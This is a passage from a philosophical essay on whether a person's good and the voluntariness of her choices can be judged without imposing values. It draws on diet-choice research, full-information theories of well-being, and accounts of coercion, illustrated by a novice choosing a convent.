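In *A contrarian view of the wisdom of the body* (1991), the psychologist Bennett Galef doubted that animals have any general ability to choose a good diet. He argued that well-nourished animals do not reliably put together an adequate diet from a range of foods, and that animals lacking a nutrient do not reliably find the one food that contains it, except in the case of sodium and perhaps phosphorus. He thought researchers had believed otherwise because their theories required animals to have this ability and because they hadn't looked critically at the data.

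Scientific American's *Animals Can Help Us Rediscover Our Nutritional Wisdom* is more optimistic. It argues that food tastes good to an animal when it meets the needs of the animal's cells and organs, and that an "attuned palate" guides the animal to what it lacks. To test this, a researcher would need a way to identify an attuned palate without relying on the animal's good health as the evidence.

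Where animals do choose well, they have often learned to. Rozin and Kalat (1971), in *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, argue that learning explains most hungers for particular nutrients. For example, a rat that lacks thiamine can connect the taste of a food with how the rat feels hours later. This is a problem for Maslow, who wanted to remove the effects of conditioning to reveal an inborn wisdom, because a rat without its conditioning would lose much of its ability to choose well.

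*Micronutrients and food choice* (Brunstrom and Schatzker, 2022) provides the most direct recent evidence about people. The researchers showed 45 adults pictures of fruits and vegetables in pairs and asked them 210 times which of two pairs they would rather have in a meal. People tended to choose pairs in which the two foods supplied different vitamins and minerals, even after the researchers allowed for calories and a general liking for variety. A second study, with 83 people and different foods, also allowed for how much people liked each food and whether they believed it was nutritious. The preference for complementary pairs appeared again, but a preference for larger total amounts of vitamins and minerals did not appear across the full set of choices.

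Brunstrom and Schatzker then looked at two-part meals, such as steak and fries, that 1,086 people had recorded in a British diet survey. When a computer shuffled the parts at random, the meals became about 3 percent less complementary. Shuffling also raised the number of meals with a large excess of some nutrient from 105 to an average of 236.

These effects are small, and liking the taste predicted people's choices much better. The measure of complementarity is rather crude. It adds up the differences between two foods, so a pair scores highly whenever one food is much richer than the other, even if the poorer one contributes almost nothing. In the first study, a portion of carrots contained 276 percent of the recommended daily vitamin A, far above any other figure for the six foods, so a taste for carrots alone could explain some of the result. Brunstrom and Schatzker acknowledge that their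 findings don't identify the mechanism, and they didn't test whether people who chose complementary foods were any healthier.

No one seems to have published a critique of this study. The published exchange over the Bristol group's work, which includes *Reply to Robinson et al* (2023), concerns a companion paper on whether people eat smaller meals when the food is very high in calories. Outside researchers remain cautious about the general idea. *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* treats a human appetite for particular micronutrients as a hypothesis. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on a later paper by Brunstrom's group prefaced some dietary advice with "If confirmed". A Finnish study, *Nutritional Intelligence?*, found that very tasty processed foods did not dominate people's ratings of snacks, but its sample was narrow and it did not measure what people ate.

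If people have some nutritional wisdom, much of it may come from their culture. *Nutritional Intelligence*, by Brunstrom, Rogers and colleagues, suggests that a traditional cuisine works like an "instruction manual" that passes on what earlier generations learned about food. But a cook who follows her grandmother's recipe can't tell which parts of it Maslow would have called biologically arbitrary. A nutritionist might be able to, but he would be relying on his own knowledge of what is healthy rather than on her choices.

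### Can health be the standard for other choices?

For Davis's infants, health is close to a neutral standard. The two observers who disagree about the novice would both want a baby's rickets to heal, and they could both accept the same X-ray. There is a little more room for opinion about how plump a baby should be. (Discover describes one of Davis's boys, after a year of choosing his own meals, as "cherubic and plump".)

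People can agree about an adult's health and still disagree about how much it matters. Suppose a nun's fasting makes her anaemic. A secular observer and a believer both accept the blood test, but the secular observer says she has chosen badly, while the believer says she has given up some health for something better. The problem also arises outside religion. A father who eats a slice of his daughter's birthday cake has not misunderstood his needs. The Last Word on Nothing points out that people also eat for pleasure and to celebrate.

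It is harder still to find a standard for careers, marriages or faiths. Judged by salary, an accountant has chosen better than a nun. A woman who stays in a job or a marriage may love it or be afraid to leave, so staying doesn't show that she chose well. A believer might judge a faith by whether it brings the soul to God, but no follow-up study can measure that, and a secular observer doesn't think there is anything to measure. Researchers could fall back on health and compare how long nuns and their married sisters live, but the result wouldn't change the believer's or the secular observer's view of the faith.

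People also get much more practice at choosing food than at choosing a vocation. Davis's infants ate several times a day, and one bad meal did them little harm. A woman might enter a convent only once, and she may not learn for years whether it suits her. If birds choose less well when someone moves their dishes every three days, we shouldn't expect much from whatever instinct people have for choosing a vocation.

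Dove's method is also harder to copy when people value making the choice themselves. He could give the good choosers' diet to other chicks because corn nourishes a chick no matter who picked it. If researchers found the most happily married women in a town and assigned similar husbands to the other women, they would be testing a different kind of marriage, since many people want a husband partly because they chose him. Families who arrange their children's marriages may care less about that, so the judges of a good choice can disagree even about how much choosing matters.

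## Can full information take the place of good conditions?

Maslow predicted that anyone who could see all the consequences would choose growth. Several philosophers have kept the condition about seeing the consequences but dropped the prediction. On their view, called a *full-information account*, a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she knew enough about her options. If the novice would still want the convent after learning everything about convents and accountancy, then the convent is good for her, whatever Maslow would have thought of it. This account would replace the benevolent elders, the good culture and the rest of Maslow's good conditions with the single condition of knowing the facts, which doesn't seem to presuppose anyone's ideal of how to live.

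Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses everyday examples to make the case for full information. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. A man has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Their actual wants are a poor guide to what would benefit them, and information could correct those wants without anyone telling them how to live. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill compared two options by asking what people fully acquainted with both would prefer. Henry Sidgwick described, but did not finally adopt, a version in which the person has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what she wants. The emotional part matters because the novice may know that the convent bell rings at five without knowing what it is like to get up for it in her thirtieth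 winter there.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although a person could do it alone.

Suppose the novice wants to examine her wish to enter the convent. She gathers the available facts that bear on it, such as how the sisters spend their days and how many of them leave. She then pictures these facts as vividly as she can, at a time when the thought can affect what she wants. Someone trying to drink less, for example, should picture the hangover on the way to the bar. She does this repeatedly, because one vivid thought rarely shifts a wish that goes back to childhood. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it cannot survive "clear and repeated judgments about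 established facts" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The novice's good is then, roughly, what she would want after this process.

The repetition reflects Brandt's view that people learn many of their desires and aversions by conditioning. A boy bitten by one dog may grow up dreading all dogs. If, as an adult, he keeps picturing what most dogs are like and nothing bad happens, his dread should fade. Brandt describes the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

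Brandt called this "value-free reflection" because nobody may use evaluative language or personal prestige to sway the person, or reward or punish her for wanting one thing rather than another. The priest can't tell the novice that the life is holy, her aunt can't tell her that it is a waste, and her father can't promise her a car if she stays at home. If her desire changes, it changes because of the facts. This is a clear improvement on Maslow's "arbitrary cultural evaluations", since the two observers could go through a script and cross out the evaluative words. They might argue about a few of them, such as whether to call the sisters' vow "obedience" or "submission", but they could replace either word with a list of what a sister has to do when the superior tells her.

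Deciding which facts count causes more trouble. For the believer, the most important fact about the convent is that God is calling the novice to it. Brandt requires only available information, as Rosati (1995) notes, and he meant what the science of the day accepts and what publicly accessible evidence supports. A private calling doesn't qualify. This may be a sensible rule, but the novice might reject it, so it isn't normatively neutral. A theorist could avoid the problem by requiring *all* the facts, whatever they turn out to be. The believer and the secular observer could then both accept the definition, but they would still disagree about what the novice would choose freely, because the believer thinks a fully informed novice would know that God exists and the secular observer thinks she would know that he doesn't.

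Whether a desire counts as rational under Brandt's definition also depends on how hard the desire is to change. Suppose two women want to enter the same convent, one because her parents taught her to want it from the age of three, and the other because she converted last spring. The same facts might remove the convert's desire and leave the first woman's intact. Brandt's definition would then count only the first woman's desire as rational, though it may have survived because she learned it so early.

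*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the opposite worry, that with enough repetition a person could wear away practically any desire. Brandt's answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". The book rejects this answer because a claim about what *would* happen is still about an imagined case. That objection seems too quick. A sugar lump would dissolve in tea and a marble would not, even if nobody drops either of them in. But we know much less about what a novice would want after picturing the five o'clock bell four hundred times than we do about sugar.

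The process also can start only from the person's existing desires. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his moral theory, argues that people who choose a utilitarian society after cognitive psychotherapy do so mainly because they were benevolent beforehand. This is partly an advantage for an account of one person's good, since the desires are at least her own and not the theorist's.

Brandt did expect people to act on the results. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses an example in which a Harvard professor is weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. The answer would be a prediction about the professor's desires, but Brandt also treats it as settling what the professor should choose. A professor who thinks he ought to stay for his students' sake could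 accept the prediction and turn the job down without getting any fact wrong.

### Railton's better-informed adviser

A hiker who knew every path in the forest would have no use for a map, so it would be a mistake to judge what is good for a lost hiker by what she would want for herself if she knew everything. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with this by separating the person who has the knowledge from the person whose good is in question. He takes an ordinary individual, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. A+ says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. If A were lost, A+ would want him to look for a map, even though A+ doesn't need one himself.

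Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He might want Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead, even after taking into account how little Lonnie would enjoy them. Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, who has the same condition but happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up. Anyone can see which of the two has recovered, much as anyone could look at the X-rays of Davis's infants.

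Railton sums up a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". If some people needed unpleasant things to flourish, he would call those things morally bad, or perhaps philistine, but still count them as good for those people. He thinks ruling this out would be wishful thinking. A secular observer could therefore despise convents and still accept that a convent was good for the novice. Railton also allows ties, so the convent and accountancy could be equally good for her.

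The adviser may still bring in an ideal of reasonableness. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self cannot want the actual self to want something irrational, and that whether a desire is rational depends on how the actual self could come to have it. Lonnie, for example, is dehydrated but has no evidence of it. If a doctor tells him, it is perfectly reasonable for him to want water, but it is less clear what would make it reasonable if nobody does. In the novice's case, the observers would disagree about which ways of acquiring a desire are reasonable, and the believer would count prayer as one.

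### The same facts, shown differently

Brandt and Railton both require vivid knowledge. Velleman objects that people can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want.

Suppose the two observers each make an hour-long film about the convent, without staging anything or adding commentary. The believer opens with the sisters singing at dusk and ends with an old nun dying among her friends. The secular observer opens with a girl getting out of bed in the dark and ends with her empty bedroom at her parents' house. Both films are accurate, but the novice may want to enter the convent after seeing one and not after seeing the other. Each observer could add the other's scenes, but they would still have to decide which scenes come first, how long the camera stays on the bedroom, and what to leave out, because an hour-long film can't show a whole life.

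A theorist could show the novice many accurate films and give a verdict only if she wanted the same thing after all of them. Lonnie would probably want water however the theorist presented the facts about dehydration. The rule favours neither observer, but it may give no verdict on the novice, and people argue about cases like hers.

Allan Gibbard, another moral philosopher, pointed out that vivid knowledge can also destroy a desire that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose a man enjoys kissing his wife. Over several weeks he pictures, in perfect detail, all the bacteria that pass between them, until he can't bear to kiss her. He has learned only truths, and nobody has used an evaluative word, yet most of us would say that the process had damaged him. Brandt's definition instead implies that his desire to kiss his wife was irrational.

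Brandt could reply that the bacteria are not relevant to whether the husband should kiss his wife, but they are relevant if information counts as relevant whenever it would change the desire. If the theorist means that the bacteria *shouldn't* change it, she is relying on her own view of how a sensible man reacts to bacteria. Railton's version works better here. The husband's informed self may have lost all taste for kissing, but he can see that his actual self enjoys it and never thinks about bacteria, and he can want him to carry on. This works only if the informed self still cares about that enjoyment.

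### One judge for two lives

Sobel defends correcting desires by information, but in 1994 he raised a serious objection to full-information accounts. He asked how one person could perfectly forecast all her possible first kisses. After she had experienced several, the next could not feel as it would have if she had never kissed anyone. The same problem arises with whole lives. The informed novice would need to know at first hand what it is like to spend fifty years in a convent, having never lived any other way. She could know this only if she had no experience of bringing up a family, but she would need that experience to compare the two lives.

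Even with full information, a person's preference between two lives can depend on which one she imagines first. Suppose the informed novice imagines living each life with perfect accuracy and rates each out of ten. If she starts with the convent, she has no children to miss and gives it 7. Family life then seems rather noisy after the silence, and she gives it 5, so she prefers the convent. If she starts with family life, she gives it 6, but she then misses her children badly in the convent and gives it only 3, so she prefers family life.

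Someone testing ice cream would deal with this by switching the order and averaging the ratings. The convent then averages 5 and family life 5.5, so family life wins. But it wins only because imagining a family first took four points off the convent, while imagining the convent first took one point off family life. Perhaps we should count only the rating she gives each life when it comes first, since the real novice will live only one of them. Then the convent wins by 7 to 6. But those two ratings come from different runs, and she gave each before experiencing the other life, so nobody has compared the two. There may be a good argument for one scoring method over the other, but it can't come from the facts about the lives, which are the same either way.

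A theorist might erase the novice's memory of the first life before she starts on the second. She would need both sets of memories back to compare the two lives, and it is hard to say whether she would then remember the silence as the woman who found it restful or as the one who found it lonely. William Connolly's test of interests, which depends on what a person would choose after experiencing the results of both options, has the same difficulty.

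Railton knew about these problems. He notes that giving someone all this information may disturb the psychology the theorist wants to measure, and that we need to allow for such interference before we say what the person's interests are. He also suggests we could predict what A+ would want by imagining A's beliefs changing a little at a time. This would work if the order of the changes did not affect the result, which he admits is "a big 'if'".

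Connie Rosati calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that one could exist. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains why she thinks lives differ from flavours. A person can eat either liquorice or peach ice cream without acquiring different tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a certain sort of person, both to live them and to appreciate them properly. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that such an adviser would be puzzling, but not that she is impossible.

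Rosati also argues that even if the adviser could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen to her. The adviser needs to feel sympathy for her friends to know what it is like for them to hear their faults pointed out, but the person she advises may have no such sympathy. In Norlin's summary of the argument, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

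The pie is perhaps not the best example against Railton, because his A+ knows what A likes and would order something else. Changes in what the adviser cares about are harder to deal with. Suppose the informed novice has felt exactly what her mother will feel when her daughter leaves home. She may now want her actual self to stay. The actual novice believes that a vocation comes before family, and she may regard this wish as the temptation her faith has taught her to expect. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. The adviser would then have to start from the novice's ideal of putting God first. But if the adviser gives up that ideal because of what she learns, the question remains why the novice should give it up because somebody else has. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether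 ordinary people would care what their adviser wanted. It would be interesting to compare the answers of people who expected their adviser to agree with them and people who didn't.

### Why correct desires at all?

Most full-information accounts are forms of *subjectivism*, the view that things are good for a person because she wants them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should consult any desires except the ones people actually have.

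Sobel reports that Enoch compares correcting people's desires to replacing a watch's weak battery. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and a new battery would have no point. In the same way, a theorist who corrects people's desires seems to assume that there is already a right answer for the desires to match. Enoch and other critics suspect that subjectivists correct desires to get the verdicts they already believe in. One of these critics, Arthur Ripstein, argues that nobody can choose between the possible corrections without looking at their results. Maslow faced a similar charge about "good conditions", which "fully informed" replaces here.

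Sobel replies that nobody who wanted to rig the results would choose full information, because it is so hard to work out what a fully informed person would want. This clears Brandt and Railton of deliberately rigging the results, but the same difficulty leaves room for bias in observers who apply the account. When nobody can check what the fully informed novice would want, each observer can assume she would agree with him.

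Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing itself. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. Correcting her picture requires only facts about what the marriage would be like, not a prior view about whether it would be good for her. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream test, in which the testers rinse people's palates, vary the order of the flavours, and can run everything double-blind. The testers don't need to know which flavour should win. He also denies that a person's good must match her actual desires to avoid seeming alien to her. Visitors to a town who ask the locals which restaurants are good don't feel threatened by the desires they form as a result.

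This answers Enoch's question fairly well for sweethearts and ice cream. Testers can agree in advance to rinse their mouths because everyone knows that toothpaste spoils the taste of what comes next. With the novice, the observers would disagree about which influence distorts judgment. The believer thinks the noise of family life makes it hard to appreciate silence, while the secular observer thinks years of silence make it hard to appreciate a family. Sobel accepts that his justification weakens wherever a correction can't give the person an accurate forecast.

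Enoch had already conceded that a theorist who openly proposes to reform our ideas of value, instead of describing the ones we have, could justify correcting desires. According to Sobel, several subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, had offered their accounts as reforms of this kind. But Enoch was not satisfied with Sobel's defence of the other subjectivists, and replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

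Later philosophers have disagreed about whether subjectivism requires these corrections. Dale Dorsey argues that it does, but not in the way most subjectivists think, and that both sides have overlooked how many purposes the corrections can serve. Eden Lin holds that an account of welfare needs no idealized desires at all (cited in Zhuang 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*).

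A subjectivist can get quite far without an all-knowing adviser. The man who has never tried pineapple will like it once he is eating it, and the bride will stop wanting the marriage once she is in it, so we could look at what they would actually want at those times. But this doesn't help us choose between two lives if each makes the person fond of it. The novice may want only the convent after ten years there, or only her husband and children after ten years with them.

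Zhuang's own objection concerns things that are good for a person for their own sake. Railton wants values to be natural facts that are independent of anyone's opinion but also have some appeal to the person whose good they are. Zhuang doubts that full information can achieve everything Railton hoped for. The doubt fits the contrast between Lonnie and the novice. Water is good for Lonnie because it settles his stomach, which he already wants. If the novice wants a life of prayer for its own sake, no further result, like a settled stomach, would show she was right.

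### Which conditions can both observers accept?

*On the limits of idealized values* lists some ways philosophers have proposed to idealize a person's attitudes: giving her all the relevant information, having her imagine the facts vividly, letting representatives of different perspectives argue or vote until they reach a result, and removing her "biases". These procedures could give different answers for the same woman, and the two observers would list very different biases for her.

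The believer and the secular observer could agree more easily on a condition used by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who required only the absence of false beliefs, not full information. His best-known example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. We can see that he should know what is in the glass without having a theory of the good life. Suppose the novice wants to join the order because it runs a hospital, but the hospital closed last year. Both would want somebody to tell her. They could also agree to point out contradictions in her plans, to keep threats and bribes out of her deliberations, and to describe the convent to her without words like "holy" or "wasted".

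The observers are less likely to agree once the theorist requires the information to be "relevant", "ideally vivid" or presented at "an appropriate time". Somebody must then decide what matters, how to show it and when. The observers could settle some of this by convention, such as showing the novice both films and tossing a coin to decide which comes first. If her answer depended on the order, they would at least know that her informed preference was less definite than either of them had assumed.

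Rosati suggests using the conditions that the person herself would accept as authoritative when she is calm and thinking clearly. This is close to normatively neutral, since the standard is the novice's own, but it makes the result depend on what she already believes about thinking well. Before she decides, she may want to talk to women who have left the order, or she may have learned to regard such conversations as a temptation. If the secular observer insists that she have them anyway, he is again applying his own idea of good conditions.

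## Can a choice be called unforced without judging the alternatives?

The believer and the secular observer would both object if somebody forced the novice into the convent. Maslow likewise said that no external constraint should push the chooser towards one option. Physical constraint can be identified without judging the options, since people who disagree about convents can still agree that a door is locked. But people who say they had no choice usually mean that their other options were terrible, and then somebody has to decide how terrible an option must be before avoiding it counts as being forced.

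### Counting only what others make impossible

Some political philosophers, including Steiner and Carter, count a person as unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible, for example by locking a door. Felix Oppenheim's definition is a little wider, since he also counted people as unfree to do what others would punish. Both observers can apply the narrower definition to a nun by checking whether the gate is locked.

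A robbery shows the drawback of this neutrality. A robber points a gun at a man and demands his wallet, and the man hands it over. By Steiner's definition he was free to refuse, because nobody physically stopped him from refusing. Colburn (2013), in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, agrees that the threat doesn't prevent him from refusing, and points out that it could only work on someone who is able to choose. Instead, the robber has arranged matters so that every practical alternative "leads to a messy death".

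Carter can reply without bringing in values. The man could keep his wallet, and he could go on living, but the robber stopped him from doing both. Since nearly everything he might do next week requires him to be alive, the robber has removed an enormous number of combinations of actions. A shopkeeper who charges two pounds for a loaf also stops a customer from both keeping the money and eating the bread, but this removes very few combinations by comparison.

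This works well for guns, but less well when the novice's mother threatens never to speak to her again if she enters the convent. The mother has removed a few conversations from the thousands of things her daughter could do, probably less than a broken leg would remove, yet hers may be the only threat that could keep the novice at home. In the interview with Costella, Carter says that the value of being free to do particular things also matters, but that theorists should not confuse it with how much freedom a person has. But whether the mother forced her daughter to stay seems to depend on the value of those conversations.

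### Does it matter whether the others had a right?

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wanted to distinguish the robber's victim from a worker who must take a badly paid job or starve. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he accepted that other people's actions limit the options of both. He said that whether this makes a choice involuntary "depends upon whether these others had the right to act as they did" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*). The robber had no right to threaten anyone, so the victim's choice is involuntary. But if the employers and landowners all acted within their rights, then on this view the worker takes the job voluntarily, even if the only alternative is starvation.

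Nozick used a story about marriage to make it seem natural that a choice can be voluntary despite poor alternatives, as long as nobody has wronged the chooser. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men want to marry, and everyone ranks the other sex in the same order. The two favourites marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or nobody. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five, but it would be strange to say that they married involuntarily. The story may be persuasive mainly because staying single is bearable. If the last woman would starve unless she married the last man, fewer readers would call her choice voluntary.

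The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a man in prison for a crime he committed is plainly forced to stay there. If force required a violation of rights, he would not be forced, because the guards have every right to keep him in. A defender of Nozick could answer that the prisoner makes no choice at all, voluntary or otherwise. But a man on parole does choose to report to the police station every Monday, and his choice seems involuntary because the authorities will otherwise lock him up, as they have every right to do.

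Nozick gives a *moralised definition*, one that depends on a judgment about rights or wrongs. Carter, who credits Cohen with the argument, explains why liberals should avoid such definitions of freedom. A liberal who wants to defend private property as good for freedom can't define freedom as the absence of violations of private property, because she would be assuming what she set out to show. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that libertarian defences of the unregulated market also rely on a moralised definition of voluntary choice. Wysocki (2021) adds that libertarians who suspend judgment about the good life have their own reason to want a concept of freedom that doesn't depend on moral judgments.

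Some non-libertarians also use moralised definitions. Braun (2026), in *Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice*, discusses disabled people in Canada who ask for assisted dying mainly because of poverty, poor housing or lack of care. She argues that a request is not voluntary enough if it comes from suffering that the state unjustly causes and could remedy. A follower of Nozick could agree with Braun about a patient's rent, pain and hours of care, and still call the request voluntary because he thinks the state never owed the patient a flat. Because both definitions depend on what is just, their disagreement about justice becomes a disagreement about whether the patient is choosing voluntarily.

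### Threats, offers and what would have happened anyway

Nozick's earlier account, from 1969, relied less on rights. It held that coercion works through threats, and that a proposal is a threat if refusing it will leave the person worse off than she would have been in the "normal and expected course of events", called the *baseline*. "Your money or your life" is a threat because a man who keeps his wallet normally walks home with it. An unemployed man normally stays poor, so refusing a low-wage job leaves him no worse off than the baseline, and the job is an offer. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since then has compared the coerced person's situation with some baseline.

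What normally happens may be a poor baseline for judging whether a proposal is coercive. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, yet is only making them a poorer offer. The opposite problem arises with a slave whose owner beats him every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating in return for a favour. Compared with an ordinary day, this is an offer, which seems absurd. Nozick saw the problem and took as his baseline the course of events that the slave himself would prefer, in which nobody has a right to beat him.

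Suppose the novice's father has paid her rent for years and says he will stop if she applies to the order. This is a threat if the baseline is last month, when he was paying, but if the baseline is what he owes a grown daughter, which may be nothing, he is only declining to continue a gift. The observers can agree on these facts and still disagree about which baseline to use.

Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), used a moral baseline to distinguish threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she has a right to be. Suppose a swimmer is drowning, and a lifeguard on duty demands a thousand pounds to pull him out. The swimmer would drown without the lifeguard, so the demand is an offer if we ignore duties. Most of us would call it a threat because the lifeguard owes him the rescue. If a passing stranger in a boat names the same price, people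 will disagree about whether he is threatening the swimmer, because they disagree about what strangers owe each other.

Wertheimer accepted this because we usually ask whether somebody was coerced in order to decide something else, such as whether to hold her to a contract, and what she had reason to expect may not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that he allowed for several baselines, depending on what is at issue. That may suit a judge who already knows which rights people have, but it is less useful to the two observers, who would first have to agree about what a daughter may expect of her father.

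In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) tried to determine whether the hungry worker is coerced without first deciding whether capitalism is just. He argued that even a wage offer can coerce if workers would strongly prefer another situation that is technologically and economically feasible, and capitalists are preventing them from having it. The offer is then attractive only as long as the capitalists keep the better situation out of reach.

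Lawrence Alexander replied in 1983 that Zimmerman's test would count nearly every worker as coerced, including a well-paid engineer as well as the hungry labourer. Capitalists could give all their capital to the workers for nothing. The workers would like that, it is feasible, and the capitalists prevent it by keeping their capital. Zimmerman could exclude alternatives that require too much of the capitalists, but he would then need a view about how much one may ask of them.

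The legal scholar Robert Hale accepted a similar conclusion in 1923, arguing that all property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to keep others out. A post called *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that, by the same logic, someone who refuses to give up a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. Hale could reply that he didn't use the word to assign blame, but then learning that an employer coerces his workers wouldn't tell us whether they have grounds for complaint.

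Cohen added that a person can be free to escape a situation that the group is not free to escape. Suppose a poor town has three decent jobs for women, only two women apply, and the rest work in domestic service. Any one of the rest could take the third job, so none of them is individually forced to stay in service. But if they all applied, all but one would have to stay. An observer who questions the women one at a time will not notice that they are unfree as a group.

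### Olsaretti's two cities

On Olsaretti's account, whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person made it. A choice is not voluntary if she made it *because* she had no acceptable alternative. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells the two cases Olsaretti uses to distinguish voluntariness from freedom.

Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a wire fence that nobody can get through. She has never wanted to leave, and she stays because she likes it there, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave. Steiner could accept that Daisy is free to leave and Wendy is not, but most people who worry about Daisy are worried that she stays non-voluntarily.

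Olsaretti's account also handles the cases that caused problems for Nozick's. The justly convicted man on parole reports on Mondays because the alternative is prison, so he reports non-voluntarily, regardless of his guilt. The hungry worker takes the job non-voluntarily if he takes it because he would otherwise starve. If he loves the work and would do it anyway, he takes it voluntarily, even though he would starve without it. Two women from the same poor village may enter the same convent, one voluntarily and the other not, so an observer needs to know a person's motives as well as her options.

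A choice can be non-voluntary without being anyone's fault, since no one put the desert there. This affects what should follow from calling a choice non-voluntary. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, argues that a libertarian who adopted Olsaretti's account would have to stop enforcing every contract that someone entered because they had no acceptable alternative. Very poor people could then hardly make binding contracts even with each other, which would make it harder for them to escape poverty. That is a serious objection to a rule that only voluntary contracts bind, but it doesn't show that the poor borrower acted voluntarily.

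Bornschein also reports an exchange between Olsaretti and Gordon Barnes about a traveller lost in the desert. A guide offers to let her follow him out. She has no acceptable alternative, but Barnes sees no injustice, and Olsaretti agrees. Olsaretti thinks it would be different if the guide demanded that the traveller first agree to work for ten years at subsistence wages, because he would then be setting his terms to force her choice. So Olsaretti can call the traveller's acceptance non-voluntary in both cases and condemn the guide only when he demands the work.

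### Acceptable to whom?

Whether a choice is unforced now depends on which alternatives count as acceptable. Olsaretti wants an objective standard, based on well-being, and suggests that an option is unacceptable if it threatens a basic need such as food or shelter. She rejects the chooser's own standard because someone might think champagne the only acceptable drink. By that standard, he would drink champagne at parties non-voluntarily, and we could hardly hold him responsible for it.

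Colburn keeps the objective standard but stresses that the chooser's beliefs about her options matter too. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe. The gun is empty, but she doesn't know that, so she acts non-voluntarily. Later he robs another manager, Grace, who has heard about Hilda and thinks the gun is empty. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded, but Grace acts voluntarily, because the gun isn't her reason for opening the safe. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, her reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepts the point but asks why some kinds of belief should affect voluntariness and others not.

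Her question becomes pressing if a novice enters a convent because she believes that God will otherwise send her to hell. Burning forever is a serious harm by anyone's standard. A secular observer thinks the threat is empty and a believer may think it is real, but on Colburn's account both should say that she acts non-voluntarily. The believer may not like what this implies about people who obey God out of fear. Colburn might avoid this conclusion by appealing to what he says about an alcoholic who gives up drink to avoid an early death. He thinks that decision is voluntary because one more drink probably won't kill the man. Similarly, one more week outside the convent probably won't damn the novice, because she is unlikely to die that week.

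Now suppose she enters because a life without prayer would seem empty to her. The believer thinks distance from God is among the worst things that can happen to anyone, so he may count the alternatives as unacceptable. The secular observer will class her with the champagne drinker. Colburn says the loss must be more than someone could reasonably be expected to bear, but the believer and the observer disagree about how much that is. Colburn later suggested measuring options by how much autonomy the person would lose, which would take her own view into account without letting it decide the matter. The secular observer would welcome that measure, because he thinks she will lose most of her autonomy in the convent.

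Colburn also narrows the standard by counting only serious harm to the chooser or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. He leaves out moral unacceptability because counting it would make some morally required acts non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond jumps in because no decent person could do anything else. If that made the rescue non-voluntary, Colburn thinks we could not praise the swimmer for it.

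Carlos is a hard case for Colburn's view. He takes a farm job among dangerous pesticides because he will otherwise starve, so he acts non-voluntarily. Someone then offers him safe work growing coca for the drug trade. Carlos thinks this is wrong, refuses, and goes back to the pesticides. Colburn accepts that Carlos now works there voluntarily, because he had an alternative that wouldn't have harmed him, but adds that there may be other reasons to improve his working conditions. Olsaretti rejects this narrower test and thinks the moral character of the options should count.

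Her view seems closer to how most of us would see Carlos, but it makes agreement harder. Suppose the novice's only alternative to the convent, apart from destitution, was a safe and well-paid job at a clinic that provides contraception. On Colburn's account, a believer and a secular observer can agree that she had an acceptable alternative. If an option's moral character counts, the believer may say she had none and so entered the convent non-voluntarily, while the secular observer says there was nothing wrong with the job and she was free to take it.

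### Raz's man in the pit

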